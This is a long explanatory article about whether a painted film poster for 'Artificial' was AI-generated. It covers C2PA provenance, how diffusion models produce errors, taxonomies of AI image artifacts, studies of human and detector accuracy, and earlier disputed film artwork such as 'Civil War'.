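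The C2PA standard has a partial remedy. The maker can keep a copy of the record in an online database and either put an invisible watermark in the picture or store a digital fingerprint of it. Software can then use the watermark or fingerprint to find the record. This helps only if the maker arranged it in advance, the mark survives the platform's processing, and the viewer's software can locate the database.

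A missing record doesn't show whether a picture was AI-generated. Many artists use programs that don't write one, or never switch the feature on. Some image generators don't write one either, particularly those that people run on their own computers. Anyone can also remove a record. OpenAI has warned that a picture without one may still have come from its tools.

A valid record is more informative, especially when it identifies a picture as AI-generated. If a picture has OpenAI's signature and a source code indicating that a trained model produced it, there is little reason to doubt it, since hardly anyone would forge evidence that their own painting was AI. A record of human painting deserves more caution, because people have reasons to want one and could get it by copying.

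Neon does not appear to have published a Content Credential for the poster. Most people saw a copy on Instagram or a news site, where a credential might well not have survived. Neon could still put a signed version on its own website, including Thompson's editing history if he painted digitally and kept one. If he used real paint, even a complete credential would begin with the scan or photograph of the finished picture.

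## Do the details look like mistakes that image generators make?

Some of the details look like mistakes that image generators make, but most of the memorable ones don't. The lettering on Garfield's backpack and the road that runs into a hill resemble faults that researchers have documented in generated images. The snakes, the long-nosed face and the upside-down aeroplane look more like an illustrator's jokes. The press has generally not distinguished between the two. Il Post calls the defects typical of AI-generated images, and Reason Why describes them as the kind of blunder that usually reveals that an image is AI-generated. Whether that is right depends on which mistakes image generators tend to make because of how they work.

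### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model is a common kind of image generator, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Its developers train it by doing the opposite. They take a real picture, spoil it with noise, and adjust a neural network (a very large formula with adjustable numbers) until it is good at working out what noise they added. The formula for spoiling the picture is:

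x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

- **x_0** is the original picture, written as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel.
- **ε** (epsilon) is the noise, a list of the same length. Each entry is an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
- **t** is how far the spoiling has gone, from 0 for the clean picture to a final value T for pure noise.
- **ᾱ_t** (alpha-bar) is a number that the developers fix in advance for each t. It falls from 1 at the start to about 0 at the end.
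- **x_t** is the resulting noisy picture.

When ᾱ_t is 0.25, for example, the noisy picture is 0.5 times the original plus about 0.87 times the noise. A person could probably still make out a large shape in it, but not a finger.

In each round of training, the program picks a picture, a value of t and fresh noise ε. It gives the network the noisy picture, t and the caption, and the network returns an estimate of the noise, ε̂. The program measures the average squared difference between ε̂ and the true ε, and adjusts the network slightly to reduce that difference.

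When somebody uses the finished model, there is no original picture. The program starts from pure noise, asks the network for ε̂, and rearranges the formula to estimate what a clean picture would be:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

It then mixes this estimate with slightly less noise than before and repeats these steps, often a few dozen times. The early estimates are blurry because almost any picture could be hidden in nearly pure noise, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is an average of the possibilities. The broad layout is therefore settled before the fine detail.

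The text affects every step. A separate network turns the prompt into numbers, which the main network uses in its estimate. Many programs also estimate the noise a second time without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two:

ε̂ = ε̂_without + w · (ε̂_with − ε̂_without)

Here w is the guidance strength. Values above 1 make the picture match the prompt more closely, but very high values tend to produce harsh contrast and lurid colour.

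### How current generators depart from this scheme

Few leading generators now work exactly like this. Since Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, most diffusion models have added and removed the noise in a compressed version of the picture, which another network expands at the end. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 (both 2024) also mix the picture and noise with a simpler formula, x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, where t runs from 0 to 1. Their networks predict the direction from picture to noise, ε − x_0, instead of the noise alone.

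OpenAI described the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI and Google say little about the design of their newest generators, so outsiders can't be sure how much of the older scheme remains in them.

Many services also have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before generating the image, which can make a large difference. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested generators on 801 deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 fully satisfied 14.9% of the prompts that could be scored. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, it satisfied 33.0%. One prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and a generator is presumably more likely to get this right if a language model has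 already done the arithmetic.

### Why trousers come out with three legs

The basic training measure doesn't refer to fingers, load-bearing structures or gravity. The network learns which shapes and colours tend to occur together, and since most photographs of hands are of normal hands, this is often enough to produce a normal hand. But photographs also show hands holding cups, folded together or half in a pocket, with varying numbers of fingers visible, so the number of fingers in a photograph is a rather poor guide to the number on a hand.

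*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains in detail how wrong counts arise in small models. A network that estimated the noise perfectly would only reproduce pictures from its training set, yet real diffusion models produce new ones. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to the network's estimate for each pixel depending mainly on the pixels around it. Different parts of a new picture can therefore come to resemble different training pictures, producing a mosaic of patches that each fit their neighbours.

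The paper's simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. If the model estimates each pixel from the three-by-three square of pixels around it, it can produce any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its square. That includes a huge number of blotchy patterns that it has never seen.

The same thing happens with clothes. Kamb and Ganguli trained small networks on FashionMNIST, a collection of tiny grey pictures of clothing, and some of the output had obvious faults: trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. Their formula, given the same starting noise, produced the same faults. The three-legged trousers come about roughly as follows:

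1. Early on, each estimate draws on a large area, and a blurry trouser-like shape appears.
2. As the noise falls, the area shrinks. Near the end it is less than about five pixels across.
3. A vertical smear on the left now looks, from close up, like part of a leg, and the network sharpens it into one. The same happens on the right.
4. If there is a third smear in the middle, it also looks like part of a leg from close up. Nothing in the calculation for that patch depends on how many legs there already are, so it becomes a leg too.

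Image generators can get fingers wrong in the same way, and they could also get the Golden Gate Bridge wrong. The bridge has two towers, but a third would look as convincing as the others from close up. A cable can also look right at every point along its length and still end in mid-air. The error we would expect in an AI image of a bridge is therefore one that looks fine in any small area but wrong as a whole.

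This account is only partly true of large generators, which use a mechanism called attention that lets distant parts of a picture affect one another directly. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a small model that had attention, the median r² (where 1 is perfect agreement) was about 0.77, compared with 0.90 or more for most of the models without it. Attention seemed to turn the mosaic into coherent objects. This fits the general experience that newer generators make fewer mistakes with fingers, though the remaining mistakes are often of the same kind.

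### Five kinds of AI error

The most useful published classification for the poster comes from Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. They divide the faults into five kinds:

- **Anatomical:** bodies that are wrong, such as extra fingers, very long necks, merged limbs or overly shiny eyes.
- **Stylistic:** waxy or plastic skin, a glossy or cinematic look, or parts that seem to come from different pictures.
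- **Functional:** things that could not work as intended, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Garbled text also belongs here.
- **Physical:** shadows, reflections or perspective that break the laws of physics.
- **Sociocultural:** scenes that are unlikely in a particular culture or period, such as swimwear at a funeral.

To develop the classification, the researchers generated more than 3,000 pictures of people and kept 450 that did not look AI-generated at first glance. Midjourney produced 207 of these, Adobe Firefly 133 and Stable Diffusion 110. The researchers put the 450 pictures on a public website with 149 real photographs and asked visitors which were real. Including a later phase with extra images, 50,444 people gave 749,828 answers.

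The researchers then labelled the faults in the 218 hardest pictures, those for which less than 80% of visitors' answers were correct. Four of them worked independently, and others checked the results. Functional faults appeared in 58.7% of the pictures, anatomical faults in 51.4%, stylistic faults in 39.0%, physical faults in 9.17% and sociocultural faults in 5.50%. A picture could have several kinds of fault.

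These figures cover only pictures of people, made by generators from 2024 or earlier, that had already passed two filters for looking real, so they are not general error rates. A picture with an error as obvious as a snake growing out of a tree would probably have failed the first filter. A companion guide, *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), uses examples from the same generation of software.

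### The poster's details, one by one

None of these researchers has examined the poster, so the comparison below is a judgement based on press descriptions of its details.

| Detail | Closest kind in Kamali and colleagues | Resemblance to a real AI error |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack lettering | Functional | Strong |
| Road that ends at a hill | Functional | Strong |
| Glowing eyes | Anatomical | Fairly strong |
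| Heavily drawn features | Stylistic | Moderate |
| Sunken bridge | Physical or functional | Moderate |
| Upside-down aeroplane | Functional | Weak |
| Branches that are snakes | None that fits well | Weak |
| Long-nosed face in the tree | None that fits well | Weak |
| Hole at the end of the path | None | Very weak |

The road is probably the best imitation of an AI error. A generator can draw a convincing road and a convincing hill and join them so that no car could get through, because nothing in the process checks for this. In *Genios*, Padilla describes a similar, ordinary AI error, a door with several knobs placed so that nobody could open it.

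The backpack also closely resembles details in pictures that Kamali and colleagues collected, such as the incomprehensible text on a woman's shirt. They specifically mention shiny eyes, too. Strong guidance can produce harsh, heavy features like Garfield's, though these may just be Thompson's usual style.

A generator would be less likely to sink the Golden Gate Bridge, because its errors tend to resemble what is common in its training pictures. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) reports a small test in which generators drew the tops of classical columns. About 60% of those that should have been Doric or Ionic, the plainer types, came out looking more like the leafy Corinthian type. By analogy, a faulty Golden Gate Bridge would look too much like some other bridge, or have too much ornament. But a generator could plausibly sink it by accident. Many photographs show only the bridge's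 towers sticking out of fog, and a generator that put water where the fog should be would produce roughly what the poster shows.

The same tendency makes the upside-down aeroplane an unlikely mistake. Airliners in photographs are almost always the right way up, so a generator is strongly biased towards drawing them that way. Current generators often fail to draw things that defy common sense even when asked to. Google's Nano Banana Pro fully satisfied 27.8% of such requests in the *GenOlympiad* test, and GPT-Image-2.5 23.0%. A generator's mistake would more probably be an extra engine or a wing growing out of the tail. However, an aeroplane in the far distance consists of very few pixels, so a tail fin on the wrong side would be enough to make it look upside down.

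The hole is hardly an error at all, since paths do sometimes lead to holes.

The poster seems to lack the most famous AI error, an extra finger. None of the published lists of oddities mentions anything wrong with Garfield's outstretched hand. In *MagicMirror*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people label about 340,000 generated images. Abnormal human anatomy was the most common fault, appearing in about 61% of the faulty images. Garfield's hand reaches towards the viewer in strong perspective, so it would have been the obvious place for a sixth finger. Thompson may have thought it too obvious. Or perhaps nobody wanted to deform the star of the film, but that is a guess.

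### Could a generator have produced the snakes and the face?

The snake's head on the end of a branch could reasonably count as an image generator's mistake. *FineGRAIN* (2025), a study of how image generators fail, lists "Surreal" as one type of failure, meaning that the picture contains fantastical or bizarre elements that nobody asked for. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which classifies errors differently from Kamali and colleagues, has a category for implausible scenes that includes a recognisable feature with the wrong identity for the thing it belongs to. The snake's head fits that description quite well.

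The way diffusion models work also gives this view some support. Bark looks like snakeskin up close, and branches are shaped much like snakes, so a model could turn a patch of one into the other. *MagicMirror* reports that badly merged or overlapping objects were another common fault. As for the face, two knots and a broken twig are often enough for people to see one in a real tree.

This makes a single snake-like branch fairly believable as an accident, but it is less convincing for the whole group because the details are too legible. Real AI errors tend to become harder to make out when enlarged. What looked like lettering contains no actual letters, and an extra finger doesn't clearly attach to the hand. Padilla enlarged the poster's details and could immediately say what they were. Hidden-picture puzzles are similarly legible because the artist fits a complete second object into the outline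 of the first, so people can be certain when they have found it.

People can use image generators to hide one picture inside another. In 2023 many people used ControlNet, an add-on for Stable Diffusion that makes an image follow a given shape, to hide faces and spirals in landscapes. Because a person chose what to hide, a hidden face in such an image is not an AI error, even though the image is AI-generated.

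The statistics do not show how often image generators put snakes in trees by accident. Wang and colleagues' category for miscellaneous irrationalities accounted for about 0.01% of the faulty images. Such mistakes may be very rare, but the people labelling the images could easily have classed them as malformed objects or bad combinations of objects instead.

### What generators still get wrong in 2026

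Older generators often made visible mistakes. In the images that Wang and colleagues collected from 2024 models, the share with at least one fault ranged from 37.0% for FLUX.1-dev to 60.4% for Stable Diffusion 3, with Midjourney at 42.1%. The researchers also trained a program to find faults automatically and tried it on 800 further prompts. OpenAI's GPT-image-1, from 2025, scored 63.08 out of 100, which corresponds to about 37% of its images being faulty or lacking the subject of the prompt. Images of objects scored 91.41, and images of people scored 45.00. But the program was unreliable and missed more than a third of the faulty images in a separate test.

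Zhang and colleagues tested newer generators by producing about 13,000 images with Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 [klein] and looking for obvious faults. They chose many difficult situations, such as crossed limbs, reflections and bodies partly behind a barrier. Imagen 4 had the fewest structural defects. The Midjourney faults the researchers kept were mostly in hands and limbs.

This part of their collection has 356 faulty images, 30 of them from an older collection. The other 326 are about 2.5% of the 13,000. That share is best treated as a minimum, because the team kept only simple pictures with one clear fault that they could describe unambiguously, so it must have discarded many other faulty ones.

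*GenOlympiad*, from October 2026, covers the newest models. The table gives the percentage of scored prompts on which each generator met every requirement.

| Generator | All prompts | Text | Physics | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 11.4 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 20.8 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
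| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 30.4 | 8.1 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 41.5 | 13.1 | 17.1 | 11.2 |

These scores are low because Hu and colleagues chose hard prompts. One prompt is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and a beautiful picture with the needle slightly off scores zero. On GenEval, an older test with simple prompts, the best scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. A prompt for a film poster would fall between the two in difficulty, with many objects to arrange but few exact requirements.

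OpenAI's image generators have improved a lot at text and space, but much less at physics. Hu and colleagues got better results overall by having GPT-6 Astra, a language model, write a program that draws the picture instead. It met every requirement on 40.5% of the prompts, but managed only 25.6% on physics, and the pictures were less attractive.

*ImagenWorld* (2026), which tested generators on more realistic tasks, found unreadable text in nearly all the subjects where text matters. It also found receipts whose totals did not match the items, distorted human figures, and edits that neglected shadows and reflections.

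### Which year's AI images the poster resembles

The poster mostly resembles AI images from about 2022 to 2024, or at least the popular idea of them. Glossy eyes and an overdone finish were typical of that period. Kamali and colleagues noticed that Midjourney in particular kept producing stylistic faults that were hard to get rid of.

The backpack could be from either period. If its lettering is gibberish, that error is somewhat out of date, although generators still get small text wrong. But Il Post's comparison with a quick AI logo might just mean that it looks cheap and generic, and a 2026 generator could produce that look without making any mistake.

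The blocked road is the detail most like a current generator's mistake, because the newest generators are still poor at spatial relations and physics. The sunken bridge and the inverted aeroplane are what someone might expect from a machine that doesn't understand what it is drawing, but they aren't typical of generators from any period. That lack of understanding was a common explanation for AI errors when generated images often had extra fingers.

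An accurate imitation of an AI-generated picture from late 2026 would have been of little use to Neon, because hardly anyone would have looked for its errors. They might have been a shadow at a slightly wrong angle or a bridge with one suspension cable too few.

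## Can people or software tell an AI image from a human one?

Most people do only slightly better than guessing, at least when the AI images have no obvious errors. Software does much better with images from the generators in its training set, but it misses many from newer ones. Software sometimes labels human work as AI, and people make this mistake very often.

### How often people are right about photographs

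In the first week of August 2024, about 12,500 people played complete games of Microsoft's online quiz "Real or Not". Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* Each game showed 15 pictures, drawn at random from about 350 real images and 700 AI-generated ones, and players had to say which were real. They were right 62% of the time. An earlier study with older generators, *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), had found almost the same accuracy, 61.3%.

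Players recognised 63% of the AI images. The published totals imply that they also recognised about 60% of the real ones, mistaking roughly four in ten for AI. Both rates are above the 50% expected from random guessing, so players had some ability to tell the two apart. Their overall score is a less useful measure because about two thirds of the pictures they saw were AI-generated, and answering "AI" every time would have scored about 68%.

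A human image can evidently look like AI without anyone intending it. Only three of the 1,000 or so pictures fooled more than 80% of players, and all three were real photographs. The hardest, which showed American troops in Afghanistan, got only 12.6% correct answers. The camera's fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's rotor blades, and the light and colours looked unnatural.

Later experiments with photographs produced widely different results. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people, who were right 54% of the time. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026 and found 85.2% accuracy.

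The choice of pictures probably explains most of this gap. Pavão used 120 cases chosen to be difficult, with AI images from Midjourney. Kim and Kim used 70 real portraits and 140 from ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3. Those AI portraits seem to have had a recognisable finish, because phone users who said they had looked at texture scored about 4 percentage points higher than otherwise similar people. Because two thirds of the portraits were AI-generated, always answering "AI" would have scored about 67% if the program was equally likely to show each one. The 85% is still a good result, but it applies only to portraits from two generators.

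### How often people are right about paintings and illustrations

People do worse with art than Kim and Kim's participants did with portraits. In the largest test, in autumn 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures and asked readers which ones a human had made. Twenty-four were human works, ranging from fifteenth-century panels to digital illustrations, and 26 were AI-generated. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 11,123 people, who on average identified 60.6% of the pictures correctly. They mistook 42% of the AI images for human work and 37% of the human works for AI.

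The organiser had screened out AI images with obvious defects, such as malformed hands, so the test was hard for anyone who relied on spotting errors. The poster for *Artificial* poses a different problem, because it is a human picture with obvious defects.

People were also more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. This happened with AI-generated favourites too. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether people like a picture more because they think a human made it, or think a human made it because they like it.

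In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) showed 356 people in China six human paintings, each beside an imitation made by Stable Diffusion 3.5, and asked which of the two was AI-generated. Participants were correct 54.9% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Accuracy varied widely between the pairs. For Frans Hals's *The Merry Drinker*, which has loose, irregular brushwork, 86.2% of participants chose correctly. For Grant Wood's *American Gothic*, only 32.6% did, so about two thirds thought that one of the most famous American paintings was the AI image. Huang and colleagues suggest that its smooth surfaces, hard contours and stiff, frontal figures match what people expect from AI. They did not test this, but it is plausible, and it suggests that illustrators with a smooth style risk having their work mistaken for AI.

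Images from an older generator were not much easier to recognise. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues showed 137 people 50 pairs of pictures. Each pair had a lesser-known work by a famous painter and an imitation from DALL·E 2, a generator from 2022. The participants were slightly but reliably better than chance at telling them apart. But the pictures were only 200 pixels wide, which would have hidden much of the brushwork.

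### Who is better at it

Artistic training seems to help a little, although the evidence is mixed. In the test that Chen and colleagues analysed, people who called art their job or greatest passion were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 59.0% for those who knew almost nothing about it. Huang and colleagues found accuracy of 46.6% for people with no art background, 58.4% for those with some and 52.6% for professionals. But their study included only 57 professionals and six pairs of pictures, so it does not rule out a modest advantage. Van Hees and colleagues found a weak link between art experience and accuracy that was not statistically significant.

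Experts may also be too suspicious. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) mentions earlier research in which expert artists did better than other people overall but tended to label unusual or abstract human art as AI. An experienced illustrator might therefore notice the poster's faults sooner than most people but also be more likely to conclude, wrongly, that AI made them.

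Familiarity with AI images helps more consistently. Chen and colleagues report 64.9% accuracy for people who regularly generate or critique AI art and 58.1% for people with almost no experience with it. Kim and Kim also found that people who saw AI images more often were more accurate. *Human vs. AI* (2024) found the same for people with more experience viewing and making them.

Kamali and colleagues showed some pictures for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds and others without a limit, and found that viewing time also had a significant effect on accuracy. Screen size may matter too, because Kim and Kim's participants scored 3.65 points higher on computers than on phones. Accuracy fell with age on both, by about 0.6 points a year on phones and 0.2 on computers. But the people who chose to use a computer may have differed from phone users in other ways.

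Microsoft's players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes and city views. Kamali and colleagues found that viewers recognised 72.7% of AI close-up portraits, compared with 77.2% of AI full-length pictures of people. These findings are compatible, because viewers know faces well but a close-up against a blurred background gives them fewer other things to check.

Huang and colleagues asked participants to rank faces, hands, clothing and background by the order in which they used them to judge a picture. Faces and hands generally ranked high, and the background most often ranked last. Most of the poster's imitation AI errors are in its background, a full landscape that most people probably check last. This may be why the poster looked normal at first to several journalists.

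Anyone who joined the guessing game would have looked for much longer than twenty seconds, and would already have been thinking about AI. Thinking about AI can cause mistakes. Participants in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues at first called too many of the pictures fake (63%), although this excess shrank after a few pictures.

### How detectors work

A detector is software that estimates whether an image was generated by AI. The five that Thakur and colleagues built are simple examples of a common type, and they process a picture as follows:

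1. The program shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. A large neural network, which other developers trained for more general tasks, turns the pixels into a list of between 512 and 2,048 numbers, **x**. These summarise textures, shapes and content, though a person could not easily read them.
3. The program multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant: z = w · x + b.
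4. It converts the total into a score between 0 and 1: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).
5. If p reaches a fixed threshold, between 0.50 and 0.58 for these detectors, the program labels the picture AI-generated.

Thakur and colleagues trained only the weights **w** and the constant **b**, on 105,000 pictures, a third of them human art. Training adjusted these values until AI images tended to score high and human ones low.

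None of these steps specifically checks whether aeroplanes are the right way up. An aeroplane a fiftieth as wide as the poster would be about four pixels wide after the first step. *Human vs. AI* found no significant overlap between the parts of pictures that people used and the parts that most affected a detector. People concentrated on distinct objects, while the detector responded mainly to fine detail and the edges of objects. A painter who imitates AI errors could therefore fool many people without much affecting this kind of software.

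A detector called DIRE adds noise to a picture and has a diffusion model reconstruct it. The reconstruction tends to be closer to the original for AI images than for human ones, because AI images resemble what the model would produce.

Other detectors use a language model to assess visible qualities. *AniPrO* (2026) describes one for anime pictures that scores features such as lighting, line quality and the spatial relationships between objects. Thompson would probably find this kind of software easier to fool, because it checks for errors like a road that runs into a hillside. This is a guess, since *AniPrO* concerns a very different style of picture.

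### How accurate detectors are on art

Detectors can be very accurate when the test images resemble the ones they were trained on. *Detecting AI-generated Artwork* (Li and Stamp, 2025) reports 97.6% accuracy on baroque, cubist and expressionist pictures. Microsoft's researchers say their detector is over 95% accurate on both real and AI images, compared with 62% for the people who played their game.

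Detectors have much more trouble with images from new generators. Thakur and colleagues trained their detectors on human art and on pictures from two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then tested the detectors on 10,000 other human works and 10,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which was not in the training set. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of human images correctly passed. Guessing would score 50%.

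| Network in the detector | Balanced accuracy, known generators | Balanced accuracy, new generator | AI images missed, new generator | Human art wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 78.3% | 43.2% | 0.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 76.4% | 44.4% | 2.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.2% | 71.6% | 52.6% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.4% | 71.3% | 53.8% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 8.2% |

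The last column gives the false positive rate in the second test. It stayed low because only the AI images had changed, becoming more like human art. So when a detector falls behind the generators, its new errors will mostly be missed AI images, and it won't necessarily label more human art as AI.

The best detector could still tell the two apart. Given a random AI image and a random human one from the second test, it gave the AI image the higher score about 97% of the time. The problem was its threshold, which was too high for the new generator. But nobody can know where to set the threshold without examples of the new generator's work, and a lower one would flag more human art.

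The five detectors also did better on some styles than others. On the new generator, they averaged 87.4% for pictures in the style of Japanese woodblock prints, which have flat colours and bold outlines, but 66.0% for realism. A painted film poster with a recognisable actor is closer to realism than to a woodblock print.

False positive rates vary widely between detectors. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) tested several on 280 works by human artists and 350 AI images. The commercial detector Hive wrongly flagged none of the human works, but its competitors Optic and Illuminarty flagged 24% and 67%. One version of DIRE, which its makers had not trained on art, flagged 99%. Hive's actual false positive rate could still have been about 1%, because 280 works is a small sample. Companies also update these services often, so the figures are not a guide to the current products.

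Most people see a poster as a small, compressed copy, and detectors can be less accurate on such copies. Kamali and colleagues describe one comparison in which cropping and compression cut four detectors' accuracy almost to chance, and another in which similar changes cut accuracy only from 90% to 85%. In *Organic or Diffused*, the three commercial detectors still caught between 92% and 98% of AI images after heavy compression. Random noise had a larger effect on Optic, lowering the share it caught from 99% to 53%.

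The commercial tests measured whether compression hides AI images. They do not show whether it also makes human paintings look AI-generated, which would matter more to Thompson.

### Why a positive result can still be wrong

The chance that a flagged poster is AI-generated depends on both the detector's accuracy and the proportion of posters that are AI-generated.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 posters are AI-generated, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it will flag 9.5 AI posters and 4.5 human ones. About a third of the flagged posters are human-made, even though the detector classifies 95% of all posters correctly. If half of all posters were AI-generated, the same detector would flag 47.5 AI posters and 2.5 human ones, so only 5% of the flagged posters would be human-made.

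In the next table, 10 of every 100 posters are again assumed to be AI-made, and the error rates come from the studies above. Those rates were measured on paintings and other art, so they may not hold for posters.

| Who or what judges | AI posters flagged | Human posters flagged | Human share of flagged posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector in the example | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| Thakur and colleagues' best detector, new generator | 5.7 | 0.2 | 3% |
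| Thakur and colleagues' weakest detector, new generator | 4.2 | 7.4 | 64% |
| People, as in the test analysed by Chen and colleagues | 5.8 | 33.3 | 85% |

The bottom row is the most worrying for artists. If people judged posters as they judged those 50 pictures, more than five in six of the posters they called AI would be human-made. Real accusations may be more reliable, since people usually make them only when they feel sure. But they might feel sure because they see a fault that a human could also have painted.

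The detector in the second row misses over 40% of AI images but is right nearly every time it flags one. It is a better choice than the detector in the example for a newspaper that wants to accuse somebody of using AI, but it might not be for a competition that wants to keep AI images out.

### What imitation does to visible clues

A visible fault is evidence of AI only if it is commoner in AI images than in human ones. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two:

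odds of AI after seeing the fault = odds before × (share of AI posters with the fault ÷ share of human posters with it)

Suppose again that 10 in every 100 posters are AI-generated, and that 30% of AI posters and 1% of human ones have garbled lettering. These numbers are invented. On average, 3 AI posters and 0.9 human ones in every 100 would have garbled lettering, so a poster with it would have a 77% chance of being AI-generated.

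If imitation AI errors became fashionable and 10% of human posters had garbled lettering, 9 human posters would have the fault, along with the same 3 AI posters. The chance that a poster with garbled lettering was AI-generated would fall to 25%, even though the image generators had not changed.

One poster can't change the rate for all posters, but viewers of this one knew it advertised a satire about OpenAI. A designer is much more likely to imitate AI errors in a poster for that film than in one for a romantic comedy, so the second calculation is closer to the right one here. The same lettering on a poster for an unrelated film would still be fairly good evidence of AI.

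An artist who decides to imitate one AI error will probably imitate several. Once a viewer suspects a deliberate joke, finding a second or third error in the poster therefore adds little evidence that AI made it, since several errors are likely under either explanation. If the errors were independent, each would multiply the odds again, and half a dozen could make a viewer almost certain.

The upside-down aeroplane and the long-nosed face are poor evidence of AI, even ignoring the possibility of imitation. Image generators seldom make such mistakes, so these details might be more common in human pictures and count slightly against AI. The backpack lettering and the blocked road are more like real AI errors, but a knowledgeable imitator would choose them too. The visible faults are therefore very weak evidence of who made the poster, and Neon's public credit to Thompson and Gravillis is much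 better evidence.

Nobody appears to have published a detector result for the poster. If a detector labeled it AI-generated, readers would have to weigh the result against that credit, and it would mean little if it came from a compressed copy on Instagram. A result of "human-made" would fit Neon's account, but the poster could still be a hand-painted copy of an AI-generated composition.

A more useful test would run the detector on the best available file of the poster and on a few dozen of Thompson's paintings from before 2022, when good image generators became widely available. If the detector flagged many of those paintings too, it would be reacting to his style, and a positive result for the poster could be ignored.

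## How does the poster compare with other film artwork suspected of being AI?

Paramount put imitation AI errors into a film's publicity before Thompson did. In June 2025 it advertised *The Naked Gun* with a poster on which the hero has too many fingers. *The Devil Wears Prada 2*, which opened in May 2026, contains a picture that looks AI-generated but was painted by a person. The poster for *Artificial* has more deliberate errors than either, and they suit its film better.

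These jokes depend on audiences who already search film artwork for AI errors. The search usually ends in an accusation. The accusers were almost certainly right about *Civil War*, but at least some of them were wrong about *The Devil Wears Prada 2*. In other cases, nobody outside the production knows whether they were right.

### AI images that viewers caught: "Civil War"

In April 2024 the distributor A24 posted a set of pictures on Instagram to promote *Civil War*, Alex Garland's film about journalists covering a war in a near-future United States. They showed damaged American cities, and commenters immediately accused A24 of using AI. Gizmodo described the main faults:

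- A wrecked car in Miami has three doors on one side.
- One of Chicago's Marina City towers is across the river from the other. The real towers stand next to each other on the same bank.
- On a patrol boat outside Los Angeles, a soldier's legs vanish into the hull.
- A swan in the same picture towers over the boat. It looks partly like a living bird and partly like a swan-shaped pedal boat, but has nowhere to sit.

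A24 did not reply publicly. The only explanation came from an unnamed person close to the film, who told *The Hollywood Reporter*, "These are AI images inspired by the movie." PetaPixel's *A24 Criticized For Using AI-Generated Movie Posters for 'Civil War'* (2024) reports that this person called the whole film a big "what if" and said the images continued that idea on social media. This explains the choice of scenes but not the use of AI, since an illustrator could also have painted imaginary ruins.

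Futurism's headline, *A24 Admits Those Ads for “Civil War” Were AI-Generated*, is overstated, because A24 itself admitted nothing. But the account came from someone close to the film, who had little reason to invent an embarrassing story, and the faults are typical of image generators. The car and the towers look right in any small area but wrong as a whole, as one would expect from the way diffusion models work.

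An image generator could have produced the swan by accident, even though it seems absurd enough to be a human's idea. Los Angeles has swan-shaped pedal boats on Echo Park Lake, so a generator could easily have put one near the city and blended it with a real swan. This makes it a little more believable that the snakes in Thompson's tree were also an accident.

One of A24's pictures also showed the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Mary Sue's *A24 Is Getting Roasted for AI-Generated ‘Civil War’ Posters*. Thompson's sunken bridge is probably not a reference to that picture, because film-makers have wrecked the bridge so often.

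The Mary Sue also noticed that some commenters were angry because the pictures showed scenes that are not in the film, something film marketers have always done. The number of angry comments is therefore a poor guide to how many people had recognised AI.

### Disputed artwork: "The Fantastic Four" and "IT: Welcome to Derry"

In February 2025 Marvel released several posters for *The Fantastic Four: First Steps*, one of which shows a crowd with flags. PetaPixel's *Disney and Marvel Deny Using AI in ‘Fantastic Four’ Movie Poster* (2025) lists a hand with only three fingers, repeated faces and odd-sized limbs. 80 Level, a digital art site, counts four fingers on the hand of the man with the flag, presumably including the thumb, and mentions a girl in the background who is missing part of a leg. A spokesperson told the film site IndieWire that "AI was not used in the creation of these posters,"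 but the company did not explain the hand.

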